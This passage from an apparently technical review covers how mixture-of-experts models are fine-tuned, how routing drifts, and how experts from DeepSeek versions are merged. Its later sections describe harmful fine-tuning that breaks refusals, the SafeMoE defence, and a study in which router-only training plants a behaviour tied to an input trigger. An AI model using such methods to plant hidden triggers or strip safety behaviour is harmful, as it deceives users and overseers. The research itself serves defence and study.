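where G, U and D are its three weight matrices, σ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A rank-1 update adds the matrix abᵀ to U, where a and b are vectors. The expert's output then changes by

(bᵀx) D[a ⊙ σ(Gx)].

Because σ(Gx) is a vector that varies from token to token, the output can move in a different direction for each token, even though the factor bᵀx is a single number. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, rank-1 updates to the experts spread the change in a layer's output over an effective 64 to 69 directions on average, compared with 21 to 25 for a rank-256 bypass around the whole layer.

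### Tuning the router first

Bai and colleagues object that load balancing makes the selection counts in ESFT unreliable. Their method, Context-faithful Expert Fine-Tuning (CEFT), therefore lets the routers adapt to the task before it counts anything:

1. Freeze everything except the routers and train them on the task.
2. Run the retrained model on the training data and calculate each expert's share of the selections, using the same formula as ESFT-Token.
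3. In each layer, take a fixed number of experts with the highest shares.
4. Train only those experts.

The CEFT experiments used OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MiniCPM-MoE and Mixtral on five question sets whose answers appear in an accompanying passage. CEFT gave more exactly correct answers than ESFT in 17 of the 20 model-dataset combinations, but its average advantage was only 0.8 points. It beat full fine-tuning by an average of 1.3 points, and for OLMoE it trained 0.5 billion parameters instead of 6.9 billion.

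These results also extend the evidence for ESFT beyond one model. On average, ESFT roughly matched or beat full fine-tuning in every model except Mixtral, where it was about half a point behind. So even large experts did not cause the severe losses one might expect from the simulation.

Router training alone accounted for much of CEFT's gain. On SQuAD, a standard reading test, OLMoE scored 26.6 per cent before CEFT, 80.5 after router training and 83.1 after the experts were trained too. Training the experts helped more when the passage contradicted well-known facts, raising OLMoE's score from 76.4 to 90.5 on NQ-Swap and from 76.9 to 87.1 on ConfiQA.

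The number of trained experts made little difference. OLMoE scored 87.5 on NQ-Swap with one trained expert per layer, 90.5 with eight and 88.1 with 32. Bai and colleagues suggest training as many experts as normally run for each token.

CEFT damaged OLMoE's general knowledge, but less than full fine-tuning did. OLMoE scored 50.5 on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, before training. After training on NQ-Swap, it scored 32.1 with full fine-tuning, 43.6 with CEFT and 48.0 with router training alone. Bai and colleagues give no MMLU scores for ESFT, so their experiments do not show whether CEFT or ESFT causes less forgetting.

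CEFT is harder to reverse than ESFT. Its published algorithm has no step that restores the original routers, so restoring only the experts would leave the new routing in place. The same applies to the recipe in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026), which adapts CEFT's two stages to data on users' preferences.

### Training for several domains at once

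ESFT produces a separate set of experts for every task. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Expert Specialization*, found that using it to train one model on several tasks together works poorly. They trained DeepSeek-V2-Lite on an equal mixture of DeepSeek's six tasks. ESFT-Gate's task average was 47.7, compared with 50.2 for six separate models, and its general average was 59.0. One likely cause is that updates for one task overwrite what an expert has learned for another.

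Their alternative, DES-MoE, assigns experts to domains during training. It needs a domain label for every example and works in three phases.

During the first fifth of training, the program freezes the experts and trains the routers and other shared parameters. It records how often the routers select each expert for each domain. It assigns an expert to a domain if its selection rate for that domain is at least 60 per cent of the rate for the domain's most used expert. If it assigns the same expert to two domains, it copies the expert so that each domain has its own version.

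In the next 50 per cent of training, all shared parameters except the routers are frozen. Each batch updates the routers and only the experts assigned to its domain. In the final 30 per cent, the routers are frozen too, and only the assigned experts change.

DES-MoE also replaces each router with a small two-layer network. This network starts by imitating the original router and gradually shifts towards the new tasks. Its training loss is

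L = (1 − α) L_imitate + α L_task,

where α is the fraction of training completed. L_imitate measures how far the new router's choices differ from the original router's, and L_task measures errors on the task.

The single model averaged 51.6 on the tasks and 62.4 on the general benchmarks, the same general score as the starting model. Training took 54 minutes, versus 118.8 minutes for six separate ESFT runs. When Li, Wang and colleagues raised the number of domains from two to six, the general average fell from 61.7 to 55.5 with full fine-tuning but only from 62.5 to 62.4 with DES-MoE.

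Assigning experts to domains contributed more than the new router. Removing the assignment lowered the task average by 4.3 points and the general average by 6.8, while removing the new router lowered them by 2.7 and 2.6. Adding the new router to ordinary ESFT on mixed data made the results slightly worse, so letting the router adapt is not enough by itself.

DES-MoE has been tested on only one model and six clearly different domains. Li, Wang and colleagues expect it to struggle with domains that resemble each other, such as historical fiction and science fiction, because their texts may use the same experts. Its early phase also changes the attention weights, so a record of the trained experts does not cover everything that fine-tuning changed. To recover the base model, a developer would need the original attention weights and routers and would have to remove any copied experts.

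### Is routing frequency the right guide?

Several methods published in 2026 test the assumption that the most frequently selected experts are the best to train. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) supports it, using a method that adds LoRA updates only to the most frequently selected quarter of the experts. In OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, also training the less used experts often brought little benefit and sometimes made results vary more between training runs. An ablation with randomly selected experts also indicated that the routing information was useful.

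Another possible score is the average length of an expert's output vector. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) compares this score with the expert's share of selections and, for each task, uses whichever performs better on validation data.

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Experts to Sub-experts*, argue that the unit of selection is the problem. They found that most neurons inside a busy expert respond only weakly to a given task, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that an expert holds neurons for several domains. Their method, Neural Sub-expert Fine-Tuning (NSFT), divides each expert into groups of 16 neurons. It scores a neuron by multiplying two shares:

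score = (expert's share of the layer's selections) × (neuron's share of the expert's activation).

The method adds up the scores within each group and, as in ESFT, selects the highest-scoring groups in each layer until their total score reaches a threshold. It then trains only those parts of the experts.

Their results were much less favourable to ESFT than DeepSeek's. Across six kinds of task, OLMoE averaged 36.4 before training and 49.9 after full fine-tuning. ESFT reached 43.4, about half of that gain and the same as a rank-64 LoRA update. NSFT reached 46.6. On questions about tables, ESFT lowered the average score of Ling-mini-2.0, a 16-billion-parameter model, from 19.8 before training to 17.7, mainly because the fact-checking score dropped from 29.7 to 21.9. Full fine-tuning raised the average to 39.3 and NSFT raised it to 34.4.

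Part of NSFT's lead may come from its learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Tan and colleagues used the same basic rate for every method, whereas DeepSeek's team had searched for a suitable rate for each one. NSFT also multiplies the basic rate by up to five for the weights it trains. The higher rate makes it hard to say how much NSFT gained from selecting neurons instead of whole experts.

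ESFT did protect general ability in these experiments. OLMoE's average general-ability score was 47.5 before fine-tuning, 46.2 after ESFT and 36.0 after full fine-tuning. Results across models support this advantage more consistently than the claim that ESFT matches full fine-tuning on the task itself.

Li and Liu (2026), in *Unlocking Every Expert in Domain-Specific Training*, start from the opposite end and ask what to do with the experts a task hardly uses. Their method, UMoE, replaces those experts before training:

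1. Score each expert by the average of gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖ over the tokens that select it, which measures the size of its contribution.
2. Remove the half of each layer's experts with the lowest scores.
3. Copy each remaining expert, along with its router vector, into one of the empty places.
4. Add a small amount of random noise to both copies, so that they can develop differently.
5. Train the whole model.

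The model keeps its original size and speed. When Li and Liu trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on 150,000 maths examples, it averaged 37.9 on six competition tests with ordinary full fine-tuning and 43.0 with UMoE. With 300,000 examples, the gain was 3.4 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, UMoE raised the share of solved problems from 16.2 to 22.2 per cent. The maths gain was smaller in a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, at 1.7 points. The noise has to go into both copies, because when Li and Liu added it to only one, the router gradually stopped using that copy and the maths average fell to 33.6.

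Choosing which experts to keep by selection frequency alone worked almost as well as using the more elaborate default score. It improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 4.8 points, compared with 5.2 for the default score and 2.5 for output length without the gate value. Selection frequency in the base model was therefore a useful guide to which experts suited maths.

How often an expert was selected after training was a much worse guide to its usefulness. The lower-scoring half of the experts received 25.7 per cent of the selections on maths text before ordinary fine-tuning and 41.6 per cent afterwards. When Li and Liu re-ranked the experts in the trained model and removed the lowest-scoring half, the maths average fell by only 0.12 points. The same procedure lowered the UMoE model's average by 5.0 points. Many experts in the ordinarily fine-tuned model were processing maths tokens while adding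 almost nothing to its average score.

UMoE shows that reorganising the experts can bring large gains, but its changes are harder to store and reverse than ESFT's. It discards half of the original experts, alters the other half and then trains every parameter, so a developer who wants the base model back needs a complete copy of it.

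## How a change to one expert alters the use of the others

ESFT freezes every router, but the fine-tuned model can still send tokens to different experts than the base model did. A frozen router keeps the same formula for scoring experts, but its input vector can change whenever training alters an earlier layer. When training changes which experts tokens go to, the change is called routing drift.

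### When a small change switches experts

Suppose training changes one expert's output for a given token by δ. If nothing earlier in the model has changed, the router in that layer still selects the expert with the same gate value g, so the layer's output changes by gδ. Residual connections carry this change forward, and the layers that follow add further changes because their inputs are different. When the token reaches a later router, its vector has changed from h to h + Δh. Attention also spreads the change to later tokens, including tokens that were never routed to the edited expert.

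The later router gives expert j the score sⱼ = rⱼ · h, where rⱼ is the router's vector for that expert. After the upstream change, the score is rⱼ · h + rⱼ · Δh. Let A be the expert that only just made the selection, with the K-th highest score, and let B be the next expert in the ranking. Expert B overtakes A when

(r_B − r_A) · Δh > s_A − s_B.

A switch therefore occurs when the difference between the two scores changes by more than the initial gap. This can happen even if the router and both experts are unchanged. The same condition applies to any other pair of selected and unselected experts, but A and B start with the closest scores. In DeepSeek-V3, the gap also depends on the bias added to each expert's score during selection.

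The effect on routing depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick point out that raising every expert's score by the same amount has no effect on routing. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses the term "router-control subspace" for the directions that alter the relative scores. DeepSeek-V3's token vectors have 7,168 entries, but a router with 256 experts has at most 255 independent directions of this kind.

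The router selects the same experts as before if every score changes by less than half the gap between the lowest-scoring selected expert and the highest-scoring unselected one. Even in the worst case, where the selected expert's score falls and the unselected expert's score rises, the two changes together are smaller than the gap. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) proves this guarantee for raw scores, and *ReMoE* (2026) proves it for the probabilities that a router computes from them.

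Suppose a layer with K = 2 has three experts, whose router vectors are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C. A token arrives with the vector (1.00, 0.95). Fine-tuning then changes the output of an expert in an earlier layer by (−0.1, 0.1) for this token. That expert has a gate value of 0.3, so if the layers in between don't alter the change, the token's vector moves by (−0.03, 0.03).

| Expert | Score before | Score after |
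|---|---|---|
| C | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| A | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The upstream change moved the token's vector by only about 3 per cent of its length, but it changed the difference between the scores of experts A and B by 0.06. That is more than the gap of 0.05, so the router now selects C and B instead of C and A. Half the upstream change would have left A in place, as would a change of (0.03, 0.03) to the vector, which raises both scores equally.

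The switch from expert A to expert B amplifies the small upstream change. Under Mixtral's formula, A had a gate value of 0.28 before the change, and B has 0.27 after it. If A outputs (1, 0) and B outputs (0, 1), the layer's output loses (0.28, 0) and gains (0, 0.27). The output therefore moves by about 0.39, nine times as far as the upstream change moved the layer's input. The next router's input also moves much further, which makes another switch more likely.

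*Router Drift Control* (2026) derives the training signal for a model that computes gate values from only the selected experts' scores. As long as the selection for a token stays fixed, an unselected expert's score does not affect the loss, so it receives no training signal from that token. Each training step therefore adjusts the experts in use without accounting for what would happen if the selection changed.

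### How often the selection changes

Near-ties between experts are common, and rounding differences can change which expert is selected. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers, often uses one program to generate the answers and another to train the model on them. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the experts that two such programs selected in a model with 24 MoE layers. The selections differed in an average of 3.69 layers per token and matched in all 24 layers for only 8 per cent of tokens. The model's output scores also differed more between the programs at tokens where the selections differed in more layers.

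Training also changes routing, in addition to these numerical differences. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that after each reinforcement learning update to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 10 per cent of the experts selected for the same response were different. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) notes that gate values may shift even if the selected experts stay the same.

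Developers can keep the selection of experts fixed during training. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduces a method that records the routing while the model generates a response and reuses it when training on that response. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes this method and an older variant that reuses the choices the training program made before the update. Both methods fix the selection only for recorded responses. On new text, the trained model's routers select experts again based on the vectors they receive.

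Over a whole fine-tuning run, the router's choice of experts can change a lot. In *Router Prior Bias*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained all of Moonlight-16B-A3B on 20,000 maths examples. This model uses six of 64 routed experts per token in each MoE layer. After training, it selected only 47 per cent of the experts that the base model would have selected for the same tokens. The figure was 48 per cent after training on code instead. Two random sets of six experts would overlap by about 9 per cent.

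Lee and colleagues then added a penalty for moving the routers' weights away from their base values. The overlap hardly changed, at 48 per cent for maths and 49 per cent for code. This would make sense if most of the drift came from changes in the vectors reaching the routers, but the penalty may also have been too weak to stop the routers' weights from changing.

The same penalty raised the average score on three maths tests from 29.4 to 44.4, so models with nearly equal overlap can have very different maths scores. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the penalty made little difference to the scores.

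Preventing routing drift by fixing which experts a model uses can reduce performance. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues made every token of a question or answer use the experts that the base model had favoured for that passage as a whole. On code, the trained model averaged 31.5 across nine tests, compared with 32.7 for ordinary fine-tuning and 39.7 when the base model's preferences only biased the routers. Fixing the experts also stopped the routers from treating tokens individually, which probably explains part of the loss.

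### How much the switches matter

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, tested how much the effect of replacing an expert depends on later layers switching experts in response. At the last token of multiple-choice questions, they replaced an active expert with an idle one in up to three layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, and measured how far the correct answer's score moved relative to its strongest rival's. When they repeated the replacements but forced later layers to keep their original experts, the average size of the effect was still 91 per cent of its normal value in Qwen3.6 and 93 per cent in Gemma4.

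Most of the average effect therefore reached the answer without any later layer switching experts. But the switches made the effect of a particular replacement much harder to predict. Xu and colleagues tested a standard method that predicts this effect from how the scores respond to very small changes. In Qwen3.6, its average error was 0.055 when later layers could switch experts and 0.0002 when they could not. In Gemma4, the errors were 0.12 and 0.0014. Taking four times as many measurements along the path from the old expert to the new one barely improved the predictions, because they still missed the jumps caused by the switches.

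This also limits what a developer can learn by testing experts one at a time. Xu and colleagues added up the measured effects of single replacements to identify the five most influential of 32 combinations, and found 69 per cent of them in Qwen3.6 and 77 per cent in Gemma4. The earlier finding that the effects of experts in different layers nearly add up came from models with very small experts, and seems less reliable here. However, replacing an expert outright is a more drastic change than most fine-tuning, and these tests covered only the last token of each question.

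### Continued training on Hebrew

The study by Bar Joseph and colleagues shows how far training on a new mix of languages can reorganise routing. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B further on text that was about 60 per cent Hebrew and 40 per cent English. They then ran matching Hebrew and English passages through the models and gave each expert the score

(p_He − p_En) / (p_He + p_En),

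where p_He and p_En are the average probabilities that the router gives the expert for Hebrew and English tokens. They classed an expert as Hebrew-specific if its score was above 0.1, which means that its average probability was at least 22 per cent higher for Hebrew. A score below −0.1 made it English-specific.

| Model | Further training | Hebrew-specific | English-specific | No clear preference |
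|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | None | 28 | 44 | 56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Continued pre-training | 22 | 19 | 87 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | None | 18 | 16 | 94 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Continued pre-training | 0 | 1 | 127 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Supervised fine-tuning only | 2 | 3 | 123 |

Continued pre-training is further training on ordinary text, and supervised fine-tuning is training on example answers. The number of language-specific experts fell from 72 to 41 in Qwen and from 34 to 1 in Nemotron. With supervised fine-tuning alone, Nemotron's number fell to 5.

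These counts are crude because Bar Joseph and colleagues averaged the scores of unrelated experts that have the same number in different layers, so opposite preferences can cancel out. A separate comparison within each layer avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion. In Nemotron, the similarity between Hebrew and English expert use rose from 0.82 to 0.96 with continued pre-training, where 1 means identical proportions.

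It is also unclear from the study how much of the drift came from changed vectors, because the training changed the routers too and penalized unequal expert use. In a trial without the penalty, routing stayed closer to the base model's.

Nemotron's average on six Hebrew tests rose from 65.6 to 68.0 after continued pre-training. Qwen's rose only from 61.9 to 62.7, and its scores fell on three of the six tests. The routing change accompanied these results, but the study does not show that it caused them. A list of "Hebrew experts" made before this training would be largely out of date for anyone editing experts after it.

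### Keeping safety-related routing in place

Drift becomes a safety problem if a model's refusals depend on where harmful requests go. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, start from earlier evidence that harmful requests consistently activate certain experts in safety-trained models, and that switching these experts off makes the models much less safe. They define the drift for a harmful request x as

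d(x) = D_KL( p_base(x) ‖ p_tuned(x) ),

where p_base and p_tuned are the probabilities that a router gives to all its experts before and after fine-tuning. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models on 5,000 ordinary task examples mixed with 500 harmful ones. They used LoRA to update only the attention matrices, leaving the routers and experts frozen. The share of harmful test requests that OLMoE answered unsafely nevertheless rose from 0 to 62 per cent. Routing for harmful requests drifted further from the original as training went on, especially in the upper layers. Training on harmless examples alone also caused drift and a smaller loss of safety.

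Their defence, SafeMoE, adds a correction to ordinary fine-tuning:

1. Before training, run the safety-trained model on 100 harmful instructions and record every router's scores at the last token of each.
2. Fine-tune the model on the task as usual.
3. At regular intervals, by default once per pass through the task data, run extra training steps that reduce the drift on the recorded instructions, averaged over all layers.

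The extra steps minimise

L_reg = average of D_KL( softmax(s_base/τ) ‖ softmax(s_tuned/τ) ),

where s_base and s_tuned are the router's scores in the two models. Lowering τ makes the correction concentrate on the highest-ranked experts. The steps need no refusals or other safe answers to imitate, because the only target is the old routing.

The table gives the percentage of harmful test requests that each model answered unsafely, as judged by a separate safety classifier. The first three models were trained on dialogue summaries mixed with harmful examples, and the other five on 500 harmful examples alone.

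| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 49 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 | 70 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 67 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 | 83 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 79 | 3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7 | 78 | 8 |

SafeMoE lowered OLMoE's summarisation score only slightly, from 49.3 to 48.9, and made training take about 2 per cent longer. The best of four existing defences left OLMoE with 13 per cent unsafe answers on the same task. SafeMoE was less effective when OLMoE learned to write database queries, leaving 17 per cent of answers unsafe, compared with 64 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. When all of OLMoE's weights could change, SafeMoE reduced unsafe answers from 58 to 2 per cent. Applying the correction only to the upper half of the layers was about as effective as applying it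 to all of them.

These results show that the correction works, but they are weaker evidence that routing alone explains the loss of safety. Because the routers are frozen, SafeMoE can restore the old routing scores only by bringing the routers' input vectors closer to their old values. Those vectors also feed the experts and later layers, so the correction may preserve other safety-related information along with the routing. Kim and colleagues do not separate the two effects. This possibility is worth taking seriously because *Understanding Safety-Sensitive Expert Behavior in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports that routing mostly follows a request's topic and that safety behaviour can change while routing stays nearly the same.

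### Behaviour that depends on unchanged experts

*Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* demonstrates this more directly by freezing OLMoE's experts and training only its routers, using data that linked a trigger in the input to a particular behaviour. The model then showed the behaviour almost every time the trigger appeared, while its accuracy on ordinary inputs held up.

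To trace the behaviour, the researchers switched off the one expert in each layer that inputs with the trigger were sent to unusually often. The behaviour then appeared only about 23 per cent of the time, whereas switching off comparison experts had little effect. Most of the reduction came from switching off a single expert in layer 2. Without the special training, inputs with the trigger already tended to go to this expert, but it did not determine the output. Since its weights were the same in both cases, the difference must come from the routing around it.

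Router training can bring out useful behaviour in the same way, as it did when Bai and colleagues trained OLMoE's routers on answering questions from a passage.

*RASA* (2026) reports that ordinary safety fine-tuning can make MoE models refuse more attacks by routing more tokens to experts that were already safe, while leaving some unsafe experts uncorrected. Such a model may look repaired, but later fine-tuning could bring the unsafe behaviour back without altering the unsafe experts, by routing more tokens to them again.

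A list of the experts a developer trained, such as ESFT provides, therefore covers all the changed weights but not all the experts that the new behaviour needs. Suppose fine-tuning changes an expert in layer 3, and this sends maths tokens to a different expert in layer 10. Switching off the layer 10 expert might remove much of the new maths skill, even though its expert delta is zero. To find such cases, a developer has to compare the routing of the base and fine-tuned models on the same text, then ablate the experts that the fine-tuned model uses more, whether or not training changed them. In the router-only OLMoE experiment, comparing the experts' weights would have shown no difference, and restoring the base model's experts would not have changed the behaviour.

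## Combining experts from two versions of the same model

Developers often release several fine-tuned versions of one MoE model. Anyone with the weights of two versions can build a third without training, for example by putting one version's experts into the other. The experts fit because both versions have the same architecture, but they may not work well. Each version's experts were trained with that version's attention and routers, and routing drift may have changed which tokens they process.

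In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) at TNG Technology Consulting, a German company, combined experts from two versions of DeepSeek-V3. One version, R1, is a reasoning model that writes a long chain of reasoning between opening and closing "think" tags before it answers. The other, V3-0324, is a general-purpose model that gives much shorter answers. They wanted a model that reasoned like R1 but wrote less text.

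### Averaging, task arithmetic and TIES

The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights. Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022, works with the differences between each fine-tuned model and the base model. If θ₀ stands for the base model's weights and θᵢ for those of fine-tuned model i, the merged weights are

θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀).

For an expert, the term in brackets is the expert delta. If the coefficients λᵢ sum to one, θ₀ cancels and the result is a weighted average. A developer can instead add several deltas at full strength by setting each of their coefficients to one.

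Deltas can conflict, as when three fine-tuned models change the same weight by +0.004, +0.002 and −0.001. The average change is +0.0017, which is smaller than either positive change. TIES, a method that Yadav and colleagues published in 2023, first discards small changes. It then determines whether to increase or decrease each weight and combines only the changes in that direction. If all three changes are large enough to keep, an equally weighted TIES merge averages the two positive ones to give +0.003.

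### How Assembly of Experts computes a weight

Assembly of Experts takes weighted averages but lets the developer choose which parts of the model to merge. It treats the model as a list of tensors, which are stored arrays of weights such as an expert's three matrices.

1. Choose a set S of tensors to merge.
2. Give each parent model a share λᵢ. The shares usually add up to one.
3. For each tensor in S, measure how far the parents differ, and merge it only if the difference exceeds a threshold δ.
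4. Copy all the other tensors from the parent chosen as the base model.

With two parents, whose versions of a tensor are W₁ (the base) and W₂, the merged tensor is

W* = λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂ if the tensor is in S and d(W₁, W₂) > δ,

W* = W₁ otherwise.

The difference is

d(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁ − W₂‖_F / √n,

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and n is the number of entries. Dividing by √n stops large tensors from passing the threshold merely because of their size.

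Suppose a tensor has four weights. They are 0.010, −0.020, 0.030 and 0.005 in V3-0324, and 0.014, −0.022, 0.028 and 0.006 in R1. The differences are 0.004, −0.002, −0.002 and 0.001. Their squares add up to 0.000025, so the norm is 0.005, and dividing by √4 gives 0.0025. With a threshold of 0.002, the method merges this tensor. If R1's share is 0.6, the first weight becomes

0.4 × 0.010 + 0.6 × 0.014 = 0.0124.

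With a threshold of 0.003, all four weights would keep their V3-0324 values.

Anyone who has V3-0324 and knows the merge shares can recover R1's first weight as (0.0124 − 0.4 × 0.010)/0.6 = 0.014, apart from rounding errors, but they cannot recover R1's version of a tensor that the threshold excluded.

The threshold resembles the first step of TIES, but it keeps or drops whole tensors. It also measures R1's distance from V3-0324, which is not R1's ancestor. DeepSeek trained both models from the original V3, so a large difference may come from the training of either one.

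The method processes each of the model's 91,991 tensors once, so the computation grows in proportion to the model's size. Building TNG's released model took less than an hour of CPU time, according to TNG Technology Consulting's *New research paper on the "Assembly of Experts" for TNG's Chimera model* (2025).

Klagges and colleagues compared two choices of S. Full merging includes every tensor. The alternative merges only the routed experts, which hold nearly all the parameters, and keeps V3-0324's attention, routers, shared experts and dense layers.

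### Between V3-0324 and R1

Klagges and colleagues compared the merged models by averaging each one's scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, and MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks. None of the models was broken or performed poorly. The average score tended to rise smoothly as R1's share increased.

Other properties changed suddenly. Answer length rose steeply when the two models' shares were about equal, though less steeply when only the routed experts were merged. Use of the closing think tag changed even more abruptly. Klagges and colleagues started every answer with the opening tag and counted how often the model closed it. Models with an R1 share of at least 0.504 usually did, and models with a smaller share generally did not. The change occurred at about the same share in both kinds of merge, so merging the routed experts was enough to produce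 it.

A gradual change in the weights can have this effect because a model chooses one token at a time. If the closing tag's score rises slowly relative to the scores of other tokens, the model's most likely choice switches to the tag when its score becomes the highest. *OckBench* (2025) also describes distinct stages in merges of two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small dense model, so such jumps are not limited to MoE models.

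Moving from R1 towards V3-0324 partly reverses the differences between them. In these experiments, this weakened reasoning gradually but removed the closing tag almost all at once. A developer therefore cannot assume that undoing half of a change will halve every behaviour that came with it.

The threshold experiments used full merging with equal shares. Klagges and colleagues raised δ in steps, which returned more and more tensors to their V3-0324 values. Their thresholds start at about 1.5, presumably in thousandths, since the weights are far smaller than one.

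| Threshold | Tensors still merged | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.5 | Most attention and routed-expert tensors | Stable |
| 2.5 | Few shared-expert tensors remain | Stable |
| Above 2.5 | Mainly the routed-expert tensors that differ most | Stable up to about 3, then falling |

The answers became shorter throughout. The score fell only when the merge began to lose many of R1's routed experts, which suggests that those experts matter most for reasoning. But the threshold removes tensors in order of how much they differ, and losing many routed experts removes far more of R1's weights than losing attention does. The experiment also used a share of 0.5, very close to the point where the closing tag appears, so small changes may have had unusually large effects on how the models answered.

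### R1T-Chimera and R1T2

These results led TNG to try the extreme case, in which the routed experts come entirely from R1 and everything else comes from V3-0324. TNG released this model as DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, or R1T, in April 2025. Every tensor is copied from one parent without averaging, so anyone can turn R1T back into V3-0324 exactly by restoring V3-0324's routed experts. However, the swap discards whatever V3-0324 had learned in those experts.

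R1T scored close to R1 on AIME 2024, MT-Bench and the programming test BigCodeBench, while producing about 40 per cent fewer output tokens. Researchers who had earlier merged dense reasoning models to shorten their answers found it hard to preserve reasoning in models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. Klagges and colleagues also cite Moonshot AI's finding, from its Kimi k1.5 model, that training with a penalty for long answers saved more tokens than merging did.

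Klagges and colleagues acknowledge that three benchmarks are a small set, and later tests were less favourable. In July 2025, TNG released a successor, R1T2, which added a third parent, R1-0528, a stronger version of R1. The scores below come from R1T2's model card on Hugging Face, *DeepSeek TNG R1T2 Chimera*. The fifth column shows how much of the difference between V3-0324 and R1 the first Chimera made up.

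| Benchmark | V3-0324 | R1T | R1 | Share of the gap closed by R1T | R1T2 | R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 59.4 | 74.7 | 79.8 | 75% | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 49.6 | 58.3 | 70.0 | 43% | 70.0 | 87.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 68.4 | 72.0 | 71.5 | All of it | 77.9 | 81.0 |
| Aider Polyglot (code) | 44.9 | 48.4 | 52.0 | 49% | 64.4 | 71.6 |

TNG measured its own models on most of these tests but took most of the other scores from published results, so small differences mean little. The 11.7-point gap between R1T and R1 on AIME 2025 is harder to attribute to differences in testing. R1T kept much of R1's advantage over V3-0324, but how close it came to R1 depends on the test.

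R1T2 is about 20 per cent faster than R1 and more than twice as fast as R1-0528, according to TNG Technology Consulting's *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025). R1-0528 is a much stronger parent, so R1T2's higher scores are not evidence that the new assembly was better. In a summarisation test, R1T2 added false statements at a rate of 5.5 per cent, compared with 7.7 to 14.3 per cent for its three parents. This shows that a merged model's behaviour can fall outside the range of its parents' behaviour.

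The first Chimera did not use think tags consistently. The earlier experiments could have missed part of this weakness because they supplied the opening tag. TNG reports that R1T2 fixes the problem, but its model card still includes a recommended setting for rare cases in which the model skips its reasoning. According to the model card, R1T2 is also more reserved than R1T but less reserved than R1-0528 on SpeechMap, which tests whether models will discuss controversial subjects.

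### Is R1's reasoning in its routed experts?

Klagges and colleagues drew two hypotheses from their results. The first is that R1's routed experts play a central role in its reasoning. R1T supports this, since replacing V3-0324's routed experts with R1's raised its score on every benchmark in the table. But this result doesn't show how much R1's other parts could do without R1's routed experts.

Combining V3-0324's routed experts with R1's attention, routers and shared experts would test that, but Klagges and colleagues do not report building this reverse hybrid.

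| Routed experts | Everything else | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-0324 | V3-0324 | 59.4 | 49.6 |
| R1 | V3-0324 | 74.7 | 58.3 |
| V3-0324 | R1 | Not reported | Not reported |
| R1 | R1 | 79.8 | 70.0 |

If the two parts contributed independently, the missing model would score 59.4 + (79.8 − 74.7) = 64.5 on AIME 2024 and 61.3 on AIME 2025. Beating R1T on AIME 2025 would count against the first hypothesis. A score close to V3-0324's would show that R1's other parts achieve little without its experts, while one close to R1's would mean that training had put enough of the skill in both parts for either to work without the other. The ESFT experiments make this last result plausible, because DeepSeek-V2-Lite learned most of its new tasks when only the shared experts were trained.

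The closest substitute comes from a dense model. In *GRIP*, Wu and Lin (2026) merged the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-4B, which differ in much the same way as R1 and V3-0324. They varied the Thinking version's share in one type of component from zero to one and held it at 0.5 everywhere else. When they varied the share in attention, the average score on five benchmarks stayed between 69.0 and 72.2 per cent, and answers became up to 26 per cent longer. Varying it in the feed-forward networks raised the score from 61.2 to 78.2 per cent and made answers 178 per cent longer.

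The 61.2 per cent came from a model with the Instruct version's feed-forward networks and half of the Thinking version's attention. The Instruct version alone averaged 58.3 per cent, so adding the attention helped little. This favours the first hypothesis, although a dense feed-forward network has no router. The Qwen3-4B results fit less well with R1T's shorter answers, since most of the extra length in Qwen3-4B came from the feed-forward networks.

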